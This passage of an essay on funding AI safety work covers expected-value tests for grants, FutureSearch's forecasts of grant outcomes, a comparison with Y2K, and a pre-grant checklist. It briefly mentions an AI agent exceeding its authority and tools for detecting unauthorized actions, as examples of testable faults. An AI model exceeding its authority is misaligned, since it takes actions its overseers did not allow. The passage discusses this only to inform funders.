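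The test is also misleading about programs that might raise the risk. Research meant to make models more reliable may also make them more useful, so companies deploy them faster. Suppose a $1 billion program has a 60 percent chance of lowering the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000 and passes comfortably. If the chances are 50-50, it achieves nothing on average. If they are 45-55, its expected harm equals its cost. When the stakes are this large, a small change in how confident the funder is that the program lowers the risk matters more than the program's price.

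### Forecasting what a grant will change

To compare grants, a funder has to estimate what each would change. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* shows one way to write the estimate down beforehand. The company, which sells an automated forecasting tool, took 18 AI safety proposals and picked a checkable outcome for each. Each outcome is that, by the end of 2028, someone outside the project takes a costly, public action that relies on its work. The tool then forecast the chance of each outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the money, or all of it.

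For Transluce, a research lab, the outcome is that two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official model tests. The forecast probability was 21 percent with no donation and 31 percent with the full $1.96 million. The no-donation forecast allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference of 10 percentage points estimates the effect of this donor's money.

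The forecasts are hard to check, even after 2028. If the donor funds Transluce, nobody will see what would have happened without the money. Pooling all 18 proposals is of limited help. The probabilities add up to 5.9 expected successes if the donor funds none of them and 8.5 if the donor funds all of them, at a cost of about $15.8 million. Chance alone would commonly move either total by about two, so eight successes could occur whether the donations worked or did nothing.

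The starting forecasts are uncertain too. FutureSearch also got forecasts for three of the projects from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how a company trained a model, Claude's estimate of the zero-dollar chance was 28 percent, while FutureSearch's was 11 percent. That 17-point gap is as large as the predicted effect of a $2.47 million donation.

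The outcomes also measure uptake, meaning whether others use the work. FutureSearch says this is not the same as impact. A government can cite a bad policy memo, for example. But a project that nobody uses is unlikely to reduce risk, so uptake is a reasonable intermediate measure. It is also hard for a grantee to redefine once the funder has written it down.

### Is Y2K a model for AI?

Y2K was much easier to test than AI risk is. Some people who worry about AI overlook this difference when they cite Y2K as proof that the world can head off a technical disaster if it starts early enough, and so do skeptics who cite it as an expensive scare.

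| | Y2K | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Two-digit years | Many known faults, but no agreement on which could lead to catastrophe |
| Date | Mostly January 1, 2000 | Unknown |
| Test | Set the clock forward | None for models that don't exist yet |
| Repair | Mostly finished once | Needs checking again with every new model |
| Unprepared cases | Countries and firms that did little | None, since one catastrophe could reach everyone |

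AI catastrophe can't be tested for in this way, so the success of Y2K repairs doesn't show that people can prevent a danger whose cause they can't yet identify. Skeptics of AI risk also lack evidence. Skeptics of Y2K repairs could point to Italy, which prepared little and had few problems in January 2000, but no single country's experience can show what happens when the whole world neglects AI safety.

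The comparison works better for failures in AI systems that people already use. An agent that exceeds its authority has a fault that testers can reproduce. *Fix on failure* is a sensible policy if a chatbot gives wrong opening hours, but not if an AI system that advises doctors makes errors that look plausible, as the PathLAN program did.

Funders could also pay for a shared library of AI test methods and results, so that regulators and hospitals don't duplicate each other's work as organizations did when checking their systems before Y2K.

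### Should funders demand measured results?

People who want stricter standards argue that without such standards, grantmakers will fund whatever appeals to them personally. Grantmakers in a small field often know the applicants, and they get no later evidence when they have chosen badly. With written criteria, they at least have to decide what matters most, and others can object. If a proposal scores badly but still seems excellent, the grantmaker can fund it and explain why. Applicants benefit too, because they know what the funder expects and can decline the money if they can't deliver it.

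The objection to strict measurement is that it favors whatever is easy to count. A training course can report its graduates every quarter, while a mathematician working on a hard problem may have nothing to show for five years and then solve it. Many of Coefficient's most important grantees looked unpromising at first. MATS began as a student side project with five fellows, and a funder that insisted on measured results in 2019 might have turned it down. But MATS is a success that people remember, and to know whether funding unproven projects works, we would also need to see how the other small projects that Coefficient funded at the time turned out.

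Funders can ask for different evidence from different kinds of projects. A program that claims to reduce common model failures should have to show fewer failures. Researchers on a theoretical project can't do that, but they can state beforehand what would count as progress and let outside experts judge later whether they made it. Neither group should have to show that it lowered the probability of catastrophe, because nobody can check such an estimate, and it is easy to produce one.

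The replacement objection is that much safety work would happen anyway. AI companies lose customers and risk lawsuits when their products misbehave, so they have a commercial reason to pay for safety up to the point where the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on tools for detecting unauthorized actions. A foundation then gives $6 million for similar tools, and the company cuts its own spending to $5 million. Total spending on the tools rises by only $1 million, and the company has $5 million more to make its models more powerful.

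The objection that companies would have done the work anyway is strongest for work they need to sell their products, and probably weakest for work that would restrict them, such as public criticism or ways to verify a treaty. A grant can still help even if a company would eventually have done all the same work. If the grant produces a safeguard a year earlier, people have an extra year of protection. Outside researchers can also publish results that a company would keep to itself. A funder can investigate by asking what companies have budgeted for, and by checking whether they build similar tools when a proposal fails to get funding.

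Some people argue that work that only prevents small incidents may delay protection against large ones, because visible failures alarm governments and lead to stricter rules. This version of the preparedness paradox is possible, but incidents hurt people, and nobody can be sure that a frightened government will choose good rules. The argument better supports publishing failures found in tests than leaving them unrepaired.

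Finally, some critics think the risk itself is overstated. Many scenarios depend on abilities no AI system has shown. Humans live all over the world in very different conditions, so even a terrible disaster would be unlikely to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki accept both points and still think the possibility deserves study. They also include outcomes short of extinction, such as people permanently losing influence over their future.

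If the critics are right, work aimed only at preventing extinction is mostly wasted, while work that also reduces hacking or dangerous medical advice keeps much of its value. A funder who is unsure therefore has some reason to prefer projects that would be useful even if the critics are right. But if the critics are wrong, this preference could lead the funder to pass over the most important work, which may have no everyday use.

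### What to settle before a grant starts

A funder can do the following before the money goes out, and much of it becomes impossible afterwards.

1. **Write down the counterfactual.** Ask who else would pay for the work, whether a company would do it anyway, and how much later.
2. **Choose one outcome that someone outside the project can check**, with a date. Record the chance of reaching it with and without the grant.
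3. **Take a baseline.** If the project aims to reduce a model failure, measure the failure now, and keep some tests that the grantee never sees.
4. **Keep a comparison group.** Draw lots among equally good proposals, and ask rejected applicants for permission to contact them later.
5. **Describe how the project could make things worse**, and agree on what signs of this would stop the funding.
6. **Set money aside for an outside evaluator.** The 3 percent that Congress reserved from the home-visiting program would come to $30 million a year on a budget of $1 billion.
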